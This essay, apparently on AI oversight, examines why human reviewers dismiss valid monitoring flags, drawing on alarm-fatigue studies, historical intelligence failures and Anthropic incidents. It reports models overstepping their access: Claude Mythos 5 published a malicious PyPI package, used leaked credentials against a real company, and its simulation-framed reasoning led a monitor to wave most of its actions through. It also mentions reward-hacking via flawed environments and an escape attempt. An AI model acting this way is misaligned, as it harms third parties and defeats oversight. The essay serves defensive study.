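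An AI team can avoid part of this problem by recording why no harm followed a flag. Suppose a monitor has raised 20 flags of one type, and in four cases an agent started something harmful before a permission check stopped it. If reviewers mark all 20 as false positives because no harm followed, the monitor's precision appears to be zero when it is 20%. The team needs separate labels for harmless behavior, harmful behavior that was stopped, and cases reviewers couldn't resolve.

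### Alarms that people stop answering

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how warnings lose credibility after a false alarm, which he called the false alarm effect. He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock and then canceled it. When he repeated the warning, measures such as heart rate showed less fear than before. These experiments measured how threatened people felt, not how they would act.

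In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task that required quick, coordinated movements and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them.

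Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they turn out to be true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because answering a random 25% of alarms catches only 25% of the true ones. If missing a true alarm would do enough harm, it is better to answer every alarm. Far fewer than a quarter of AI flags may be real, so a reviewer who used matching would skip almost all of them.

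Later laboratory experiments found that people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against the underlying data. This held even when checking took effort, but the effect depended on how much other work they had. A flag should therefore link directly to the actions that triggered it, and reviewers should have time set aside for reading flags.

### Missing targets because they are rare

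Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people who look at every item can still miss rare targets. Their volunteers searched cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport X-rays. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), they missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

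Some of the misses may happen because people press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 volunteers look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and food, with average response times under three seconds. Half of the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Volunteers without this key missed 10% of the tools when tools were common and 31% when only 2% of pictures contained one. Volunteers with the key missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates was not statistically significant.

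Review software should have an undo button, since one takes little effort to add. It probably won't solve the problem for transcripts, though, because a reviewer who dismisses a transcript after reading it for ten minutes is not acting by reflex. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) also notes that letting people correct their answers does not remove the effect in harder searches.

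The evidence from working experts is more worrying. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. However, Fleck and Mitroff note that a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy.

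How often each type of target appears also affects whether people spot it. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees agents skip permission checks may therefore be no better at spotting an agent that tampers with a safety test.

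*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications to find out how searchers change when targets are rare. People remained about equally able to tell targets from other items, but they wanted more evidence before saying that a target was there. This shift in threshold was large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. In most of the rare-target conditions, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and serious AI misbehavior is rarer than that.

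A reviewer, like a monitor, escalates cases that seem suspicious enough to cross a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer's impressions of harmless and real cases form two bell curves 2.5 standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the reviewer misses 11% of real cases and wrongly escalates 11% of harmless ones. If a long run of harmless flags pushes the threshold up by one standard deviation, the reviewer wrongly escalates only about 1% of harmless cases but misses 40% of real ones. Colleagues may even see this as an improvement, because they notice unnecessary escalations but never hear about the misses.

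It is reasonable for reviewers who expect few real cases to ask for more evidence before reporting one. But they can start requiring more evidence without anyone weighing the harm a missed case could cause.

The same problem can occur in a short queue. If one in 1,000 flags that reach people is a serious case, a team reading 50 flags a week will see one about every 20 weeks. The reviewers aren't overworked, but they learn to expect nothing serious. A better automated filter would help by sending them more of the real cases and making those cases less surprising.

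### Too many alerts and too much trust in the software

Security operations centers, where analysts watch computer networks for intruders, have had trouble with false alarms for much longer than AI developers have. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, including many false positives, and routinely miss critical signals. They also report that 71% of analysts experience burnout. That figure doesn't show how many real alerts analysts miss or whether the number of alerts causes the burnout, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about missed cases.

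Srikumar and Nguyen add that reviewing an AI agent's decision often takes knowledge of the field the agent works in. A bank's agent may reject a customer for a defensible reason or a discriminatory one, and a reviewer can't tell which just by being good at sorting alerts. Adding reviewers may therefore help little if they don't understand the agents' work.

Reviewers can also rely too much on automated help, accepting what the software suggests and failing to look for what it missed. In an AI pipeline, the risk is greatest with model-written summaries of flagged transcripts. If a summary describes an agent's file deletions as routine cleanup, a tired reviewer may never open the transcript to check whether anyone asked for them.

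*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review from 2012, includes a breast screening trial in which 28,204 women's mammograms were each read both by one person with software that marks suspicious areas and by two people without it. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, at 7.02 and 7.06 per 1,000 women. One reader with software recalled slightly more women for further tests, 3.9% against 3.4%. So automated help doesn't necessarily make experienced readers like these worse.

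The order in which people see information also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image themselves before seeing the computer's prompts than when the prompts appeared with the image. An AI team could copy this by showing a reviewer the agent's instructions and the flagged actions, asking for a first judgment, and only then revealing the summary and the monitor's score. This is impractical for very long transcripts, where the reviewer will need the summary to find the right place, but the reviewer could still judge that part of the transcript before seeing the model's assessment of it.

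### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Direct evidence from an AI developer comes from training environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks. A model attempts many of these tasks and learns to score higher. If a flaw lets it score well without doing the task, training rewards it for cheating.

Anthropic built an automated system to review all its environments before and during training, and a person ruled on each one it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than the system could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs.

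In August Anthropic reported that human reviewers had in some cases wrongly dismissed flagged environments as false positives, and that flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic doesn't say how many flags the reviewers dismissed or why. Overload is an obvious possibility because the queue was so strained, but the company doesn't make that connection. The rarity of real problems is a less likely cause. If most of the flags during the freeze were correct, about one environment in ten had a real problem, and the share among flagged environments must have been far higher. Reviewers would then have had little reason to assume that the next flag was false. Other possible causes are unclear criteria, reluctance to delay training, and flaws that were hard to see.

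Mistakenly dismissing a flag on a flawed training environment can affect a model's later behavior. To study this effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, it doesn't measure how much harm the dismissed flags did.

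Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make its monitors more precise. Stricter criteria should help if reviewers dismissed flags too quickly, and more precise monitors should help if earlier false alarms had led them to do so. Because the cause is unknown, it makes sense to do both.

### Limiting and grouping the queue

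A team can cap the number of flags sent to reviewers. Suppose 120 flags arrive each week and reviewers can read 50 properly. Without a cap, the backlog grows by 70 a week, and after ten weeks a new flag waits 14 weeks. In practice, reviewers would probably read faster instead, and quality would fall without anyone having decided to accept that. With a cap, the team has to choose which 70 flags go unread each week, ideally those with the least expected harm, and can keep a record of them.

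The experiments support a cap only indirectly. Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been answering faster just before they missed a target. But when other researchers made people slow down, rare targets remained hard to find. A cap gives reviewers time to read carefully, but it doesn't make them expect to find anything.

Grouping duplicate flags is probably the easiest improvement. Suppose a harmless script produces 40 of a week's 50 flags, and two of the other ten are real. Grouping the script's flags into one item raises the share of real items from 4% (2 of 50) to 18% (2 of 11). This should help keep reviewers attentive because people adjust to how often alarms are true, although that is an inference from the alarm experiments, not the result of a test of grouping.

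Grouping flags can hide a real case among harmless ones. If one of 40 grouped flags is real and a reviewer opens two at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. The software should therefore group flags by cause, not just by similar wording, and split off any agent with unusual access or a different instruction. Dismissing a group should not suppress future flags of the same type indefinitely.

### Adding known positives

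Mixing known real cases into the queue is one of the changes with the best experimental support. Most other attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have tried forcing delays, showing half of the picture at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out areas the searcher had not looked at.

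Becker and colleagues asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. They mixed 50 pictures that were certain to contain a target into 150 or 250 ordinary ones. In one version with 150 ordinary pictures, students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary pictures, up from 68.7%, and false alarms stayed very rare.

When every added picture had a T in it, students got better at finding T's but not O's. So a team that adds only cases of deleted files should not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting tampered test results. It needs examples from every severe category, including kinds of misbehavior it has never seen in practice.

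Chen and Howe compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many added targets, keeping the workload equal. The added targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Readers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that readers had become better at telling targets from non-targets. They therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes the same drawback in an earlier remedy, bursts of common targets with feedback.

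In AI review, more false alarms at this stage may be acceptable if each escalation takes only half an hour of a second person's time, but not if it stops a training run.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling searchers after every item whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect worse, presumably because they nearly always learned that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave students feedback only on the added pictures, all of which contained a target, and these students did better than those who received no feedback. A team should therefore tell reviewers promptly when they have caught or missed an added case, but should not send a "correctly dismissed" message after every harmless flag.

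Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people who saw fewer examples of a category, and got no feedback, began to include things they would previously have left out. AI reviewers who rarely see real misbehavior might similarly start to escalate trivial shortcuts if they get no feedback. A few agreed examples of what does and doesn't count as misbehavior would give them a fixed standard.

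Airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners at once when they have found one. Becker and colleagues report that detection rates rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. Detailed performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is. An AI team that adds fictitious cases to keep its reviewers alert can also use them to measure recall.

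*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewarding people for finding rare targets also helps. One method in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), misleading people about how many targets they have missed, helps too, but it would be a bad idea for a team whose reviewers need to trust its records.

### Second readers, rotation and written reasons

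Good evidence, mostly from hospitals, also supports using a second reader. In a Spanish screening program with 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016) found a sensitivity (also called recall) of 94.8% with two readers and 87.8% with one. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), a second reader raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6% and the share of women referred for further tests from 1.24% to 1.36%.

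The gains from a second reader are modest because human readers, like similar monitors, tend to miss the same cases. If their mistakes were unrelated, two readers who each caught 63.9% of cases would together have caught about 87%. Second readings also add a lot of work. The Spanish program found 11 more cancers with two readers, or about one for every 2,600 extra readings. Second readers therefore make most sense for severe categories of misbehavior, and they should judge the transcript before learning what the first reader decided.

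Either reader should be able to escalate a severe flag without the other's agreement. In the 2009 study, one reader spotted a cancer, but the two readers dismissed it after discussing it.

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. This supports breaks and short sessions. It is weaker evidence for rotating reviewers into other jobs every few months, which might bring in fresh eyes but would lose expertise. There is also some evidence for specialization. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites experiments in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type. A team could let each reviewer specialize in one or two severe categories and rotate the categories occasionally.

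None of these search experiments tested requiring a written reason for each dismissal, but there are practical arguments for it. A colleague can check a specific reason, such as "The user asked in the second message for these files to be deleted," in a minute, whereas "false positive" only restates the decision. Specific reasons also make it easier to notice when a dismissal rests on what the reviewer already believed about the agent. At two minutes each, writing reasons for 50 dismissals a week takes less than two hours. The main risk is that reviewers start pasting in the same sentence, so someone should occasionally compare a few reasons with the transcripts.

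These measures compete for the same time. A team with 50 readings a week might divide them like this.

| Use of the week's readings | Readings | Flags from the monitors that get a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known positives | 8 | 0 |
| Severe flags, each read by two people | 12 | 6 |
| Other flags, each read once | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 36 |

The team reviews 14 fewer flags than if it used every reading on a new one. Suppose reviewers would otherwise catch 70% of the real cases they see. If real cases are spread evenly among the 50 flags, reviewers would have to catch 97% of those they see to make up for the 14 flags they no longer review, which none of these measures is likely to achieve. If the earlier stages rank flags well enough that the last 14 contain only 5% of the real cases, reviewers would have to catch only 74%. The team should check how well its ranking works before it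 gives up those readings.

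## Reviewing a flag without explaining it away

Even a rested, attentive reviewer can dismiss a flag that points to a real problem because a harmless explanation seems to fit. The explanation is often partly true, which makes it harder to doubt. An American lieutenant dismissed a warning this way in 1941, as did Israeli intelligence in 1973 and 2023, and one of Anthropic's monitors in a 2026 test.

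### The radar report at Opana

At 7:02 on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, Army privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott picked up a large group of aircraft on their radar at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu. They called the information center at Fort Shafter at about 7:15. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, the radar stations were due to shut down at 7:00, so the center was not expecting calls. The plotters had just left. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who took the report, was on his second day of training, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. Tyler knew American B-17 bombers were due from the West Coast, assumed the radar had found them, and told the operators not to worry.

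The B-17s were real and arrived during the attack. Tyler's guess was sensible, since American planes flew to Oahu regularly and Japanese planes never had. But the expected flight explained only why some aircraft might appear on the radar, not why the contact was so large. About a dozen B-17s were coming, while the first Japanese wave had more than 180 planes. The radar couldn't count planes, but Tyler could have asked whether a dozen bombers would produce a contact that size.

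The destroyer Ward's report of a submarine had reached naval headquarters at 7:12, three minutes before Lockard's call. Navy officers suspected another false sighting, and an Army officer assumed Lockard was reporting expected bombers. Each explanation was reasonable on its own. Someone who had heard both reports would have had to assume two unrelated coincidences on the same morning to dismiss them, and might instead have used the remaining 40 minutes to get some guns manned.

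AI reviewers will often know a true fact like Tyler's. For example, if the security team is running an exercise today, that can seem to explain every flag that looks like an attack. The reviewer should check whether the exercise includes this agent, this machine and this hour.

### Israel's "Concept" in 1973

Tyler made one guess under time pressure, whereas Israeli military intelligence had an explanation ready long before the evidence arrived. It believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to strike deep inside Israel and cripple its airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 war, called this belief the "Concept."

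The Concept came from good intelligence and had probably described Egyptian thinking accurately. But in late 1972 President Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. Egypt's army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land that its anti-aircraft missiles could protect, so it no longer needed to destroy Israel's airfields first.

Israeli analysts kept interpreting new evidence through the old condition. They thought the troops massing at the canal were part of an exercise. When the Soviet Union suddenly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, they thought Moscow might have quarreled with its allies or might fear an Israeli attack. In an October 5 intelligence assessment, they acknowledged that Egypt's deployment looked offensive but still rated war unlikely, because they believed Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed.

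The Concept included a partial test, since the arrival of the right aircraft would have raised the alarm, but it didn't test whether Egypt still thought it needed them. Analysts could therefore watch carefully for the aircraft and still not learn that Egypt had changed its mind. An AI team would make the same mistake if it assumed that an agent can't do harm without internet access and watched only for that access, because it would miss the agent altering test results on an internal server.

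### The plan and the warnings before October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking around 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had held a version of Hamas's plan, known as "Jericho Wall," for five years. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israel found an outline in 2018 and a more detailed operational version in May 2022. The plan called for overrunning the army's Gaza Division and attacking Israeli communities.

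Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces Hamas wanted to build, not an attack it was preparing. The plan also went far beyond the army's worst case, in which several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. A Southern Command document from November 2022 spent one of its approximately 60 pages on a large attack above ground, and called it a "raid." In July 2022 a senior officer had ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but nobody carried them out, according to Ynetnews.

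The officers had some reason for their reading, since armed groups do write plans that they never use. But a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, pointed out that Hamas had been practicing this one. Shortly before the attack, the sergeant, identified only as V., wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that it was "no longer a plan only on paper," in an e-mail reproduced by IDA, an American defense research institute. Only two or three fairly junior people in military intelligence took this view. In October 2026 the Israeli news site Walla reported that the division's intelligence officer had rejected the possibility of a raid despite warnings passed to him. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, have also said that they reported Hamas training near the fence and that their superiors discounted their reports.

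The training showed that Hamas was becoming able to carry out the plan, but not that it intended to, because a group that is only building its forces also trains. When the evidence can't show whether a plan is an ambition or an intention, it is safer to prepare for what the other side could do. The officers instead kept the harmless interpretation until something disproved it.

### The signs of the night before

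The first signs of the attack came at about 9 p.m. on October 6. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* lists dozens of Israeli SIM cards that became active in Gaza, Hamas members going down into tunnels, and indications that Hamas was preparing rockets. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, counted five warning signs that night. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before.

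They also thought Hamas might be bracing for an Israeli attack, because details of a cabinet meeting about killing its leaders had leaked. The border was quiet that Friday after a summer of Friday riots, which reassured officers. Hamas's deception contributed to that calm. The signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert, and the army did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division.

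The SIM cards show that a reviewer's conclusion can depend heavily on the comparison they choose. According to Michigan Public (2025), the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found that 45 cards had gradually become active and that its agents dismissed this because a similar number had done so a year earlier. But Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes a far larger number than before, across a wider area. The two accounts may be comparing that night with different earlier episodes. The Shin Bet had the records, but it also had an interest in showing that its mistake was understandable. If Israel Hayom is right, a simple count would have shown that the earlier activations were a poor precedent.

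Even exact precedents would have been weak evidence if there were only a few. If one SIM activation in five came before an attack, three in a row would still pass without an attack about half the time (0.8³ is 51%). The absence of an attack also doesn't prove that an episode was harmless. Intelligence gathered during the war indicated that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023.

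Explaining the signs separately also hid how unusual the combination was. As an invented example, suppose each of five signs appears on one harmless night in 20, all five nearly always appear before an attack, and an attack comes on one night in 5,000. If the signs are independent on harmless nights, all five will coincide on only one such night in 3.2 million, so an attack is almost certain when they do. But a single military exercise could produce several of them. If all five coincide on one harmless night in 200, the chance of an attack is only about 4%, which is still ample reason to wake some soldiers.

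A reviewer should therefore look for one explanation that covers all the signs. Fear of an Israeli strike could explain the rockets and tunnels, but hardly the Israeli SIM cards, which seem useful mainly to people who expect to be in Israel. An exercise could explain all three, so officers would have had one specific claim to check instead of five separate reasons not to worry.

The army's investigators blamed a rigid mindset and the lack of a structured assessment, and found no negligence that night. They thought a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert. This is plausible, but the army was investigating itself and already knew the outcome. A later review led by retired general Sami Turgeman found that the army's earlier investigation had not examined Jericho Wall, according to All Israel News. Another retired general, Roni Numa, was still investigating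 the handling of the plan in July 2026. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," Numa said, according to Israel National News.

Numa was also shocked that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. Model-written summaries of transcripts carry a similar risk because they may leave out an unusual detail that would make an expert doubt the agent's explanation.

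### How Claude Mythos 5 persuaded a monitor

In the historical cases people supplied the harmless explanation themselves. An AI agent that writes out its reasoning can supply one to its monitor.

In the most worrying of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to open an account, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

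According to its prompt, Mythos 5 had no internet access, and in its written reasoning it kept describing the internet as simulated. When it encountered PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet," but one step later it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. It assumed the machines that installed its package were scripted actors. As with the Concept, the model treated evidence against its explanation as further support for it.

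Anthropic later ran the incidents through part of its offline monitoring, the Claude Opus 4.8 monitor and the filter that follows it.

| Incident | When the monitor saw the agent's reasoning | When it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | No figure published |
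| Internal research model | Caught the incident, because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it | Would probably have missed it |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. Given only the same commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of them. Anthropic has not published how often the monitor flags harmless runs without the reasoning. If it also flagged half the actions in ordinary security exercises, the improvement would be worth little.

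The research model's case is a good argument against simply hiding the reasoning from the monitor. That model broke into a real company's system, but its commands and their results did not make the harm obvious. The monitor caught the incident only because the model eventually realized what it had done and wrote that in its reasoning.

### Anthropic's revised reading

Anthropic's staff had also believed the models at first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this account, the models had attacked real systems because they mistakenly believed they were in a simulation.

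In September Anthropic withdrew that reading. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were, and it blamed its hurry to disclose the incidents. The July account was right that a misconfiguration left the internet open, but Anthropic now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

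In several experiments, Mythos 5 judged the evidence differently than it had during the incident. In one, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, without what had come before it. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. This suggests that the context biased its reading. But the 79% would be more informative alongside the same test on results from a genuine simulation, because a model that called almost everything real would also score well.

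In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it continued just as often, in about 45%. So what it wrote about the simulation was a poor guide to what it would do. When it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet, it stopped using that route to publish the package, so it wasn't entirely indifferent to whether its target was real.

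The July post had also cautiously noted that the newest of the three models behaved best because it stopped once it realized its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the single transcript had shown a lucky outcome.

The new reading has weaknesses too. Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions changed with how the questions were worded, and Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal state gave only weak evidence. METR has yet to report on the incidents. Still, the new reading rests on several kinds of evidence, while the first rested mainly on the models' own account. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the kinder explanation, though there is no public evidence that this influenced it.

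### Judging actions before explanations

The reasoning misled the monitor in one incident and exposed the harm in another, so a team should use it but not start with it. For a flagged transcript, this could work as follows.

1. One monitor reads only the instructions, the agent's actions and their results. Another reads everything, including the reasoning. The pipeline keeps the higher of the two scores, so that a good explanation can't cancel a suspicious action.
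2. A person reads the version without reasoning and writes down what the agent changed, whom it affected and whether the instructions allowed it.
3. The reviewer then opens the reasoning and turns the agent's explanation into a claim that someone can check. "This is a simulation" becomes "The package registry at this address belongs to the test environment."
4. The reviewer checks that claim against something the agent did not write, such as network records or the owner of the environment.

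A large gap between the two scores is itself a reason for review. If the actions look bad but the full transcript looks fine, the difference is mostly due to the explanation, and the reviewer should check it first. If only the full transcript looks bad, the agent may have described a harm that the actions don't reveal. A team would have to measure how many extra false alarms come from flagging these gaps before doing so on all traffic, but it could start with agents that have dangerous permissions.

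The third step works best with specific questions. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the model had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the authorization did not extend that far. A reviewer who asks only whether an action seems authorized may accept the same vague answer.

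### Competing hypotheses on one flag

Intelligence services have a more formal method for avoiding a premature explanation, called analysis of competing hypotheses, which longtime CIA officer Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list several explanations and try to disprove each one, instead of collecting support for the one they favor.

Suppose a monitor flags a coding agent for switching off a logging service for 40 minutes. Its assignment was to make a slow set of tests run faster, and it wrote that logging was slowing them down. (The case is invented.)

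The reviewer first lists the possible explanations. The agent may have reasonably thought it was allowed to stop the service (a permitted fix). It may have known that the service was off limits and stopped it anyway to finish the task (overreach). Or it may have wanted to hide something (concealment). The reviewer then lists the evidence and marks whether each item fits each explanation.

| Evidence | Permitted fix | Overreach | Concealment |
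| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wrote that logging was slowing the tests | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The tests ran faster with logging off | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The instructions were to leave shared services alone | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| The agent also stopped logging on a machine that ran no tests | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Its final report left out the change | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
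| Network records show nothing unusual in the 40 minutes | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

The reviewer then removes evidence that fits every explanation, because such evidence can't help choose between them. This removes the first two rows, including the agent's own account. An agent hiding something would probably have given the same reason, and the reason could even be true.

Next, the reviewer counts the items that don't fit each explanation. Three don't fit the permitted fix, and overreach and concealment have one each. The reviewer then checks how the result would change if an item were wrong. If the network records covered only half of the 40 minutes, the main evidence against concealment would be much weaker. If the second machine stored files for the tests, overreach would fit every item.

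Finally, the reviewer reports how likely each explanation seems and names the evidence that would distinguish between them. In this case, that evidence is a list of the files that changed on the second machine while logging was off. Checking the list might take ten minutes, and the reviewer would learn far more from it than from rereading the agent's reasoning.

The method ignores base rates, so the tie does not mean the two explanations are equally likely. Suppose overreach has been 200 times as common as concealment in past flags of this kind. Suppose also that stopping logging on the second machine is 20 times as likely under concealment as under overreach, and that a quiet network is a quarter as likely. Together, the two items favor concealment by a factor of five, which changes its odds from 1 in 200 to 1 in 40. The chance of concealment is then about 2%, which is still high enough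 to justify the ten-minute check.

### What controlled tests found

The method is popular with intelligence services, but experiments have found little benefit. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization to half a day of training in the method or to no training. All the analysts then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 pieces of evidence, such as the man's language. The correct answer under Bayes' rule was a tribe with a 46% probability.

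| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |

Random guessing would have given 25%, so neither group did well. Trained analysts were more likely to discount uninformative evidence and test their assumptions, but far less likely to use the base rates. They were also less consistent in scoring the evidence, and about a third reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. When they listed future evidence to look for, it was no more likely to count against their conclusion than to support it.

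Only a fifth of the analysts trained in the method followed its rule of counting just the evidence that doesn't fit a hypothesis, so the experiment arguably tested a half-learned version. That version is still the relevant one for AI monitoring, because the analysts had half a day of training, which is probably more than most AI reviewers would get.

A better objection is that the task supplied all four explanations. Nearly everyone in both groups listed them, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its main use in reviewing flags. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do even worse on real problems, which are messier. They may be right about accuracy, but this doesn't answer the objection.

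Other tests had broadly similar results. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence of varying reliability and found no advantage for those using the method. They also discuss an experiment by Martha Whitesmith, in which the version taught to British analysts had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias (the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes) or on the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. An earlier test with 24 people found less confirmation bias with the method, but only among those without analytic experience.

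Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, had more success with statistics. They mathematically corrected probability estimates from the same group of British analysts to make them consistent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61%. An AI team could ask three reviewers for separate probabilities and rank difficult flags by the average. It should not use the average to overrule a lone reviewer who wants to escalate a severe case, because V. would have been outvoted.

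For most flags, the full table is not worth the time. A reviewer can keep the useful parts by writing down two other explanations, crossing out evidence that fits every explanation, and checking the base rate. Dhami and colleagues also recommend "consider the opposite," a simpler technique with better experimental support. People imagine how they would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. A reviewer who is reassured by a quiet network log could ask whether a noisy one would have changed the decision and, if not, give the quiet log little weight too.

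### Devil's advocates

Another remedy is to make disagreement someone's job. After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its prevailing estimates. Its nickname, *ipcha mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely." Its officers can choose their own subjects and send papers to senior decision makers without approval from the analysts they criticize.

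The department still existed in 2023, and in the weeks before October 7 the army also set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. Ynetnews reports that the teams reexamined the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement, and largely agreed with it at the end of September. Their next deadline was in November. The army's inquiries still listed a lack of critical review of its estimates among the causes of the failure, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025).

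This failure shows that a second group can examine the right assumption and still come to the same wrong conclusion. One failure doesn't show that devil's advocates are useless, since nobody has counted the mistakes they prevented. Betts's warning that colleagues learn to ignore an appointed critic doesn't quite fit this case, because the critics mostly agreed with the first group.

A critic who has the same records and the same question as the original reviewer will often find the same answer persuasive. An AI team should therefore give its critic a narrow task and some power to get new evidence. Each week, one team member could act as critic, taking five recent dismissals at random and spending half an hour on each trying to show that it was wrong. The critic would have to propose another explanation and could order one further check, such as a search of the network logs. Random selection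 makes the challenge less personal, and rotating the job makes it harder for colleagues to discount the criticism as one person's pessimism.

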